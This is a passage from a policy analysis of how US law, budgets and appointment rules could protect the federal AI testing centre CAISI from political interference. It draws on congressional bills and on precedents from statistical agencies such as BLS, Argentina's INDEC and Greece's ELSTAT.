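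The bill would also not have kept either director in the post. The White House could still have pushed out Collin Burns after four days, because the bill does not limit the reasons for dismissal. Its three-month deadline for appointing a director runs from the date it becomes law, and no deadline applies to later vacancies. Even if Congress had passed the bill in 2025, the post could have stood empty from July 2026, as it did.

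The clause on expert hires also has a drafting problem. It caps the number of people the Secretary appoints "under this subsection" at 15, but the same subsection covers the centre's ordinary staff, so read literally, the cap could apply to everyone. Committee members evidently understood it to cover only the highly paid specialists. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap on "critical technical experts", then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

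The bill would do more to accommodate the arrangement for White House control reported in the autumn than to prevent it. The director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Such access might have given CAISI's tests more weight in June. But the replacement text also requires the director to define the covered systems "in coordination with" the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Director of National Intelligence and others, whereas the earlier draft let the Commerce Department settle the definition alone. Because the definition determines which models the centre has to evaluate, White House officials would have a say in the scope of the monitoring.

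The annual report is the part of the bill most like the National Climate Assessment. The bill names the official responsible, lists the required contents and makes the report due 90 days after the president submits a budget. The report must compare the AI capabilities of the United States and its foreign adversaries and describe new capabilities that could affect national security. The climate case suggests three weaknesses. The report goes to two congressional committees, which need not publish it. The Secretary submits it, so a political appointee controls the final text. And the due date depends on a budget that presidents often submit late. Still, the bill would entitle the committees to a report they had no right to in June 2026, and they would know if the Secretary failed to send it.

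The sunset clause makes all of this temporary. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the section would end in January 2032, eight months before the end of the last financial year for which it authorises money. The centre could stay open after that, but only at the Commerce Department's discretion, as it does now. The statutory promise of confidentiality to developers would also lapse, so they might be reluctant to share anything sensitive in the months before the section ends.

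Congress does not reliably renew even laws that have strong support. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats, lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and temporary extensions have kept it going since. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035, but the current extension lasts only until 11 December 2026. A small testing centre would have fewer supporters. It is sensible to make Congress reconsider a programme as new as AI testing, which is the usual argument for a sunset clause, but a compulsory review in the fifth year could do that without closing the centre if Congress fails to act.

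### Where the bill stands

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none on 25 June. It reached unanimity partly by leaving the hard questions for later, including the budget, which Obernolte had tried to raise. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to authorise the centre without endangering the bill's progress. The American Institute of Physics tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the committee vote.

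Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, as this bill's predecessor did. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) records endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a last action on 11 September 2024, when it too passed in committee. It never reached a final vote, despite support from the leading companies and both parties.

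Congress could also put the centre into law as part of a larger bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have been drafting a framework that would do this and also preempt many state AI laws. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill. Attaching the centre to a larger package might help it pass, but it would also tie an uncontroversial proposal to disputes about state powers.

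The committee approved H.R. 9333 on the same day, also by 29 to none. The bill would direct NIST to create a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database. It would require NIST by law to monitor incidents, but companies would not have to report any.

### The Senate's version

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, would also require a centre inside NIST within 90 days. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 26 February 2026, before any of the year's disruptions at CAISI. Its section on the centre has no sunset clause, so the mandate would last until Congress repealed it. This would protect the centre from abolition better than the House bill would.

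The bill is weaker on measurement. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The bill lists 17 functions, ranging from testing existing metrics to listing occupations that need training in AI. The centre would assess AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information, but the bill does not specifically require it to test the leading American and Chinese models. The bill also sets no schedule for evaluations, although it requires the centre to meet with agencies and companies twice a year, and the director of NIST to consult a group of outside experts every quarter and report to Congress on their contributions every year.

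The Senate bill requires the centre to publish some tools and guidance on securing AI systems, a kind of duty that the House committee removed from its own text. But under the Senate bill, a company decides which of the material it supplies is confidential, and on the most natural reading, the director of NIST may release that material only in "aggregated, deidentified" form. A reader might learn that several unnamed models helped with a dangerous task, but not which ones, and so could not follow any model's successors over time.

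The same secrecy would have been useful in one way in 2026. Because the Senate bill allows only the company and the centre to see confidential material, staff who reported informally to a White House office would have been barred from passing on a developer's secrets, though they could still have discussed their own conclusions. The House bill has no comparable limit. The Senate bill would have made no difference to the dismissal of directors or the withholding of evaluations.

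The Senate bill is a second attempt. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee approved the 2024 version, but it was left out of the annual defence bill, where its supporters had hoped to include it. *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the bill tracker PolicySoup, shows the new version still in committee.

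### Fixing the date and leaving the method open

Some supporters of good monitoring would still be wary of a detailed statute, because the technology changes much faster than Congress can amend a law. H.R. 9363 gives some grounds for this concern because it names seven security threats, including jailbreaks and "model serialization attacks", which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model. The list is reasonable in 2026, but a similar one from 2022 would probably have left out AI agents, which the committee had to add by amendment this time. Congress has spent more than two years failing to create the centre at all, so it is unlikely to update such a list promptly. Staff might then spend their time testing for certain threats because the law names them, even as those tests matter less each year.

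A law can require an assessment by a set date and leave the method to staff. The Global Change Research Act does roughly this. The eight areas it requires assessments to cover are broad enough to have lasted since 1990, and scientists have used new climate models and added new subjects in later editions without asking Congress. The law constrained the Bush administration where discretion did the most harm, in deciding whether to produce an assessment at all.

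This reply is convincing about methods, but it leaves two problems. First, officials who dislike a report can publish one on time with little in it, and courts will rarely judge its quality, so the law also needs to set some minimum content. Second, if the report is due only every four years, a president can spend nearly a whole term dismantling the work before anyone has grounds to sue. A six-month deadline makes the breach obvious within the year, while the staff and their test materials are probably still there.

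For AI, a workable clause might require the director to publish results every March and September for the most capable models available to the American public, whether American or foreign. Staff would choose the tests, explain any changes from the previous round and state when they had withheld details for security reasons. Such a clause would not date quickly. Had it been in force in 2026, the instruction to stop publishing, which officials could decide on privately, would have led to a breach of the law by the end of September. H.R. 9363 does almost the opposite by naming the attacks that staff should study and leaving the publication of results to their director's discretion.

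## Funding: appropriations, contracts and money from outside the annual budget

Even if Congress wrote CAISI into law, the centre would depend on yearly appropriations. It has received about $10 million a year for three years. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to more than double that, but by early December Congress had not decided.

### The yearly cycle, step by step

The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Planning starts much earlier. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that officials began work on the fiscal 2028 request while Congress was still considering fiscal 2027, so they had to choose how much to request for testing models that nobody had built yet.

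The appropriations process begins when NIST proposes a budget to the Commerce Department. The department sends its own version to OMB, and the president sends the result to Congress. Officials can drop a programme at any of these stages, and outsiders normally see only the final version. Congress can ignore the president's request, but a proposal to close a programme can do damage before anyone votes on it, because staff start looking for other jobs.

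Authorisation is separate from appropriation and handled by different committees. CAISI has no authorisation of its own and works under NIST's general powers. This is a smaller risk than it may seem, because Congress often funds programmes whose authorisations have expired.

Most programmes depend on their appropriation to survive. Congress is supposed to pass 12 spending bills before 1 October. If it is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, which generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels and doesn't let them start anything new. Without one, unfunded agencies have to stop most of their work. This happened for 43 days in autumn 2025, and some official statistics were permanently lost.

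After the president signs a spending bill, NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and OMB review it, and Congress approves it before NIST receives the funds (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress finished the fiscal 2026 bill on 15 January 2026 and required these plans within 45 days of the bill becoming law. Slides that Gates and Szakal presented on 27 March describe NIST's plan as "under Executive Branch review", and so do their slides of 16 June. The June label may be left over from the earlier slides, but if it was accurate, NIST still had no approved plan more than eight months into the fiscal year.

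The president can also withhold money that Congress has appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets him hold it back for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers his request to cancel it. If Congress does not agree, he has to release it. In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were up. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, considers this tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit over the money continued.

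NIST's research money does not expire at the end of the year, so the same tactic would delay CAISI's funds without cancelling them. A few months' delay would still matter to a centre that tries to test models within weeks of their release. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published in November 2026 by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their appropriations.

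An agency can also lose staff while its budget stays the same. Szakal reported that NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, mostly through schemes that encouraged people to resign or retire early. Its laboratory budget that year was $857 million, the same as the year before.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent advice on science and technology. The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and published around 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. By 1995 it cost about $22 million a year.

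Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. The House voted narrowly in June 1995 to save the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final spending bill provided only enough money to close it, and it shut at the end of September. The 1972 law that created the office is still in force, so in principle Congress could reopen it just by funding it in a spending bill.

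Congress has not passed that appropriation in 31 years. The most serious attempt came in 2019, when House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart the office, but the final bill left the money out. By then the Government Accountability Office had set up a larger technology team, which weakened the case for a second one. The office's original staff had also left long before, so the $6 million would have paid for a new organisation with the same name.

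H.R. 9363 would leave CAISI open to the same fate. A court could order the Secretary of Commerce to establish the centre, but could not order Congress to fund it. The old office had a bipartisan board of legislators, which ought to be about the best protection a programme could have against other legislators, but the board didn't save it.

### The CVE programme

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that companies, governments and security tools can all use the same name for it. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has operated the catalogue since 1999. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, funds it.

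A letter from a MITRE vice-president to the programme's board, which became public on 15 April 2025, warned that the contract would run out the next day. Hours before the deadline, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, to March 2026. The whole arrangement, which also covered a related list of types of software weakness, was worth up to roughly $58 million over nearly two years, according to federal contract records.

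CISA later described the episode as a problem of contract administration and denied that money had been short. If that is right, the episode is more worrying for other programmes, because a delayed signature nearly closed the catalogue without any decision by an official or vote in Congress.

Alternatives appeared almost at once. On 16 April, several members of the programme's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, intended to make the catalogue less dependent on one government. A computer security centre in Luxembourg launched a decentralised numbering system, GCVE. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May, though a 2022 law had required it to build one and work was already under way. These alternatives gave users somewhere to go if the American catalogue stopped, but users could lose the common reference that made CVE useful if each catalogue numbers flaws in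 its own way.

The programme passed the March 2026 deadline without another public emergency. CISA still funds it and MITRE still runs the catalogue, so the programme depends on one agency's contract. In September 2025 CISA said it was considering more diverse funding, but it opposed handing the programme to the private sector, arguing that software companies have reasons to play down flaws in their own products. AI developers would have the same conflict of interest if they paid for a catalogue of AI incidents.

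### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. It recommends changes but cannot fine anyone or write regulations. Congress created the board in a 1990 law, but it did not start work until January 1998, over seven years later, because it had no money for most of that time.

During his first term, Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing the board. Congress instead gave it $11 million for fiscal 2018 and $12 million for fiscal 2019. In 2025 he again proposed closing it, by the end of September 2026. In January 2026 Congress gave it about $14 million in the same package of bills that funded NIST.

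The board survived because its law stopped the president from closing it unilaterally and because enough members of both parties kept voting to fund it. It costs very little by federal standards, and it had support from trade unions and the chemical industry's main trade association. Companies also benefit from learning what caused explosions at competitors' plants, which can help them prevent their own.

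The board's budget did not protect its capacity. Congress funded it each year, but from May 2020 until early 2022 it had only one member out of a possible five, and a backlog of about 20 investigations built up.

### CAISI's budget

AI testing has some of the same advantages. In an April 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations, including the software company Workday and a software trade association, asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI, but did not name a figure.

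Federal Budget IQ reports that for fiscal 2026 Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" on expanding that work through CAISI. Because CAISI's figure is only a maximum, NIST could spend $2 million on CAISI and the rest on other AI research without breaching either instruction. The same law restricts agencies from cutting listed programmes without the appropriations committees' approval, but it is hard to say what would count as a cut to a programme with no minimum. Changing "up to" to "no less than" would cost nothing and would be the easiest improvement available to Congress.

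The administration has sought more money for the centre rather than using this gap to cut its funding. In its fiscal 2027 budget submission, NIST put CAISI's existing base at $11 million and requested another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal give the total as $28 million, apparently because they count $947,000 of routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget as part of the increase. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the background paper for a July hearing, the extra money would pay for 34 new posts.

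Of the $16 million, $11 million would go to rapid testing and $5 million to research and "the publishing of evaluations of frontier models". In the submission, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 in 2029 with the increase, compared with four and five without it. The administration asked Congress in April for money to publish more evaluations, but in June it reportedly told the centre to stop publishing them.

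The target would not have shown the change very clearly, because it counts reports on frontier models without requiring any to cover American ones. CAISI published at least four such reports in 2026, all on Chinese models, so by that count alone the centre is doing what its base budget pays for.

Hiring is one reason to want a larger budget. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The budget submission lists most of the new research posts at salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000. Pay and benefits would take less than a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go to outside contracts, equipment and services.

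| Yearly amount for CAISI | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | The stopgap continues funding at existing levels |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee only |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Congress has not decided |
| $100 million | Amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

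The House bill would authorise less than the administration has requested. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient", as Roll Call reported, and offered the amendment for $100 million before withdrawing it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. Babin, the chairman, suggested in the House Science Committee's opening statement that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". All three seem to want more funding, but Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew what the centre's work would cost.

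The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, around eight times CAISI's budget, to do broadly similar work in a much smaller economy. The comparison is rough because the institute's remit includes research that CAISI doesn't do. It doesn't prove that CAISI needs eight times as much, but it suggests that $100 million would be an ordinary budget for a national testing body.

### The cuts proposed for NIST

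CAISI also depends on its parent agency, NIST, for buildings, computers, contracting staff and much of its technical help. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $832 million for NIST, $325 million (28%) less than the year before. Members of a House subcommittee instead proposed $1.28 billion, MeriTalk reported. Congress approved $1.847 billion, which the Senate Appropriations Committee presented as a rejection of the administration's cuts. The House passed the spending package 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15.

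The headline figure is misleading, though, because it includes $663 million in earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects, such as university buildings in their home states. Gates and Szakal show that without earmarks, NIST's budget rose from $1,157 million to $1,184 million, about 2%. Congress saved NIST from a deep cut, but the money for the agency's own laboratories still fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

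The request for fiscal 2027 was $854 million, which the House Science Committee calculates as a cut of 53.8%. Excluding earmarks, the cut is about 28%, and more than half of that comes from ending a programme that advises small manufacturers. Laboratory funding would fall by about 14%. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts the proposed cut for the group of science agencies that includes NASA and the National Science Foundation at 31.3%, which is larger than both the 28% and 14% cuts.

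The House Appropriations Committee approved its own version by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The bill kept the manufacturing programme but gave NIST's laboratories $725 million, about $4 million less than the president requested and, according to the committee's Democrats, $119 million less than in fiscal 2026. If CAISI's increase came out of that sum, other NIST laboratories would face deeper cuts than the administration had proposed, and their managers would have good reason to resist.

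The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. The Stand Up for Science Foundation found that the Senate's figures for most civilian research accounts were close to those of fiscal 2026.

Congress has not passed final appropriations for fiscal 2027. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that another stopgap is the most likely outcome, probably lasting until February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. Unless Congress makes an exception for CAISI, the centre's funding will stay at about its old level during those months. Even if a bill in the spring gave it a large increase, the centre would have only six months to use a full year's extra money for hiring.

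### Other ways to pay

Congress could give CAISI money for several years at once, which would get it through late budgets and shutdowns and let it sign longer contracts. This would protect it much less well from a hostile majority, because Congress can take back what it has given. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to protect broadcasters from political pressure, but in July 2025 it cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. The corporation began to close down within weeks.

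Another option is to fund a programme outside the appropriations process. Congress arranged for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, to draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that later Congresses could not easily withhold it. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in May 2024. In February 2025, however, the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, declined to collect the next quarter's money, telling the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed none.

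Industry fees have the advantage of growing with the industry. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from the companies it regulates, mainly drug makers, under agreements that it renegotiates with them every five years. In return, it accepts target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before those deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. If the effect was real, companies made drug approvals less safe through ordinary negotiations over what the agency would do in return for their fees.

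Dependence on company fees would probably be worse in AI, because there are so few companies to charge. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, losing one would remove $20 million. Testing of American models is also voluntary, so a fee for each test would give developers a reason to stop volunteering. Chinese companies whose models anyone can download would presumably pay nothing. A levy with a rate set by law, owed whether or not a company cooperates, would avoid most of these problems. But it would need a new statute, and the companies would lobby over the rate whenever the law came up for renewal.

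An endowment is a fund whose investment income pays for the work. Donors can't threaten to withdraw money they have already given, so even company donations would create less dependence than yearly fees. But the fund would have to be large. If it can safely spend 4% a year, covering CAISI's present $10 million would require $250 million, and $100 million a year would require $2.5 billion, about twice NIST's annual budget without earmarks. Testing costs could also rise faster than the income. And if the centre did poor work, nobody would have an easy way to make it improve or stop.

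Several funders can share the cost, ideally ones with opposing interests. Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has received roughly half its core funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two large studies that linked fine particles to early death. The institute commissioned a reanalysis, which confirmed the main findings in 2000, and industry found that result harder to dismiss because car makers helped fund the institute. However, either side can still withdraw half the money. Each funder may also hold back in the hope that the other will pay, and staff have to satisfy sponsors who disagree about which questions are worth asking.

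## Who appoints and dismisses the people who measure

A programme with a legal mandate and a full budget can still lose the person who runs it. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, a few hours after the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published weak employment figures. The BLS continued to publish unwelcome figures after her dismissal. In Argentina, by contrast, the government replaced its statisticians and official figures were false for years. In Greece, prosecutors pursued the head of the statistics agency for reporting accurate figures.

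### The jobs report of August 2025

BLS estimates monthly job growth from a payroll survey of about 121,000 businesses and public bodies. It publishes a first estimate early the next month, before many of them have replied, and revises it twice as late replies arrive. On 1 August, BLS estimated July growth at 73,000 jobs. It also cut its estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000.

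The revisions removed 258,000, or 89%, of the 291,000 new jobs that BLS had reported for those two months. The correction was about 0.16% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the economy. Monthly job growth is a small difference between two very large totals, so a slight error in either total can account for most of the reported growth.

Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the figures. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence that anyone had manipulated them. McEntarfer would also have had difficulty changing the figures, because career staff calculate the estimates and the commissioner normally sees them only when they are final, a day or two before release. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

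McEntarfer had taken office in January 2024 for a four-year term. The law that sets the term adds "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal. A commissioner can therefore stay on under a new president, as McEntarfer did for six months, but only for as long as the president allows it.

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a long-serving deputy commissioner, ran BLS for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, by 51 votes to 47. Hours earlier, according to Mutikani, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. BLS has continued to publish bad news under Matsumoto. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*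 (2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs that month, and that BLS also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs.

The dismissal therefore does not seem to have changed the numbers. Anyone who wanted to falsify them would have needed help from many career employees, any of whom could have told a reporter. A false series would also have diverged from other records. Once a year BLS checks its survey against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs. In September 2025, a preliminary check suggested that the survey had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000.

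An AI testing centre has less of this protection than BLS. Its tests keep changing, so more depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge. Outsiders also have nothing like tax records to check a score on an unreleased model against. CAISI's two changes of director in 2026 could have affected its findings more than McEntarfer's dismissal affected the jobs figures, and outsiders would have found it harder to notice.

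### Staff losses and disbanded committees

Career staff were the main protection for the jobs figures, and the government now has fewer of them. The American Statistical Association, the main US professional body for statisticians, has tracked the losses. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025), its project's report for 2025, records that all 13 main federal statistical agencies lost staff that year. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports staff losses of 14% to 88% since fiscal 2024 at the 11 agencies with available figures.

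| Agency | Staff in fiscal 2024 | Staff in fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Energy Information Administration | 371 | 246 | −34% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | 800 | 484 | −40% |
| Social Security's research and statistics office | 70 | 22 | −69% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | about 100 | 12 | −88% |

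Most of these people left because of government-wide buyouts, dismissals of new employees and orders to return to the office, which is why few of the losses look like retaliation for particular statistics. Most agencies kept to their publication schedules. The exception is the education centre, which had three employees left after March 2025. Of its 74 studies and data tools, 25 are now inactive. Elsewhere the damage is harder to see. BLS collects fewer prices for the consumer price index and has stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. On 1 July 2026, 12 of the 36 leadership posts at BLS were vacant, and only six of the 13 agencies had a permanent head.

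Early in 2025 the administration also disbanded ten committees of outside experts that advised six of the agencies, saying the committees had served their purpose. The committees met in public, and their members included academics, business people and others who used the data. Such users are among the people most likely to notice when an agency changes a method for a bad reason.

Staff who talk to reporters take a risk too. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Agriculture Department was ending its yearly survey of food security. Bowen and colleagues recount that the department then suspended a dozen employees of its Economic Research Service, including the acting head, while it investigated who had disclosed the decision.

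Government statisticians may become easier to dismiss. A new job category for federal employees who influence policy, Schedule Policy/Career, removes most of their protections against dismissal. According to Pierson and colleagues, a June 2026 order placed about 8,000 people in it, including some statisticians at OMB and the chief of staff of the Economic Research Service. Erica Groshen, who led BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that statisticians' jobs do not affect policy, although the numbers they produce do. If the administration disagrees and extends the category to the statisticians who produce the jobs report, it could dismiss them as easily as it dismissed McEntarfer.

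### Argentina's price index

In January 2007 the government of President Néstor Kirchner removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute. Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of holding down prices, had been pressing her team for the names of the shops they visited, which the law kept secret. With that list, he could have pressured only those shops to keep their prices low. The government gave Bevacqua's job to someone more cooperative, and the reported inflation rate fell. The lower figures also saved the state money, because payments on some of its bonds rose with the index.

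Removing a specialist well below the head of the institute was enough to corrupt the country's most closely watched statistic, and a law that protected only the head would not have protected that specialist.

People inside and outside INDEC quickly noticed the manipulation. Its employees protested, and some provincial statistics offices published their own indexes, which rose much faster than the official one. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites between October 2007 and March 2011 and found inflation of about 20% a year, compared with an official rate of about 8%. In 2011 the government fined private economists for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began announcing the average of those estimates.

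In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina, the first member it had ever censured over inaccurate data. The government introduced a new index a year later, but few people trusted INDEC again until Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. His administration suspended the price index for several months, brought back some of the specialists its predecessors had pushed out, and started a new index in June 2016. The IMF lifted its censure that November, almost ten years after Bevacqua's removal.

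The IMF had no power to reappoint anyone, so the repair of INDEC, Argentina's statistics institute, had to wait for an election. The repair still left INDEC dependent on the government of the day. In February 2026 INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned after President Javier Milei's government postponed an updated price index.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greek officials misreported the country's budget deficit for years. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has the right to question member states' accounts and had raised doubts about the Greek figures since 2004. In October 2009 a newly elected government admitted that the deficit was several times larger than its predecessor had indicated. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed both deliberate misreporting and poor methods.

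Parliament responded in March 2010 by creating a new statistical authority, ELSTAT, outside the finance ministry. Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the IMF, took charge that August. In November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of national income, up from the 13.6% published in April. Eurostat accepted the figure without reservation and has accepted Greece's deficit figures ever since. The institution recovered its credibility in under a year, much faster than INDEC, because it had a new law, a new head and an outside body that could confirm the new numbers.

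Georgiou's critics accused him of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that Greece's lenders wanted. Prosecutors charged him in 2013 with a crime that carried a possible life sentence. Judges dismissed the case several times and prosecutors revived it, until the Greek supreme court ended it in 2019. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty, because he had sent the deficit figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. He had argued that European rules made the agency's head solely responsible for the figures. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had not given him a fair hearing.

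Boards are a common way to stop one politician from controlling an agency. In Greece, the board became a way to punish the agency's head, because members who had not done the calculations claimed the right to vote on the results. A board for an AI testing centre could safely approve the budget and the general programme, but should have no vote on individual findings. Since 2015, European law has similarly given the heads of national statistical offices sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases.

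The director of an AI testing centre would also need protection after leaving office. If the centre finds that a leading company's model is dangerous, the company could lose billions of dollars and might sue the people who signed the report. A statute could require the government to pay for their defence and shield them from liability for professional judgements they made in good faith.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and removal protection

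Until 2026, American legislators' standard way to keep a president from dismissing an official was removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld it for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of law.

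The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept its protection. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while her case continues. The justices relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", so their reasoning does not help a testing centre founded in 2023.

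A body that only measures and publishes might still be able to argue that Congress can protect its leaders from dismissal. The majority described an agency as exercising executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", for example by writing binding rules, judging cases or suing. CAISI does none of these. But the argument is probably weak, because the old exception for expert bodies with little executive power came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Court overruled whatever was left of that case. The argument would become weaker if Congress let the centre compel companies to hand over models or information. Congress might therefore have to choose between giving the centre legal powers over developers and making its leaders hard to dismiss.

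CAISI's director has a better chance than most of being protected from dismissal, because the Commerce Department appoints the director, who works under the head of NIST. Lawyers call such officials "inferior officers". Older rulings let Congress limit the dismissal of some of them, and the Supreme Court left the question open in *Slaughter*. A clause protecting the director would be worth including, but nobody could rely on it until the courts had ruled, which might take years.

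Multi-member boards now offer much less protection from a new president. When members had staggered terms and could be removed only for cause, a new president had to wait years to appoint a majority. Now the president can probably dismiss them all at once. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a board acts. Such rules suit regulators, whose critics want to stop them from acting, but would suit a monitoring body badly, because a president could silence it by dismissing a few members and leaving their seats empty.

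Congress has two more modest options. The first is to require advance notice, as it does for the director of the Census Bureau. The president must send Congress written reasons 60 days before dismissing the director, which would be enough time to finish and release most AI evaluations. The rule has not really been tested, because the last confirmed director, Robert Santos, resigned in February 2025, partway through a fixed five-year term. The Court might see a required delay as another limit on the president's removal power.

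The second option is to settle in advance who takes over. At BLS, the career deputy took over and little changed. At the Census Bureau, Bowen and colleagues report that the administration replaced the career official who was acting as director with a political appointee who already had another full-time job. A law could make the most senior career scientist acting head whenever the post is vacant. This would be the easiest safeguard to defend in court because it would not limit the president's power to dismiss. The president would also be less tempted to dismiss a director over a bad result, because the replacement would probably have worked on that result too.

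### Answering to the legislature

Some measuring bodies avoid the problem by not answering to the president or a minister at all.

| Post | Who appoints | Term | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner of Labor Statistics | President, with Senate consent | 4 years | President, for any reason |
| Director of CAISI | Commerce Department | None | Commerce Department, for any reason |
| Head of the Government Accountability Office | President, with Senate consent, after Congress suggests names | 15 years, once only | Congress, for listed causes |
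| Director of the Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the House and Senate | 4 years | Either chamber |
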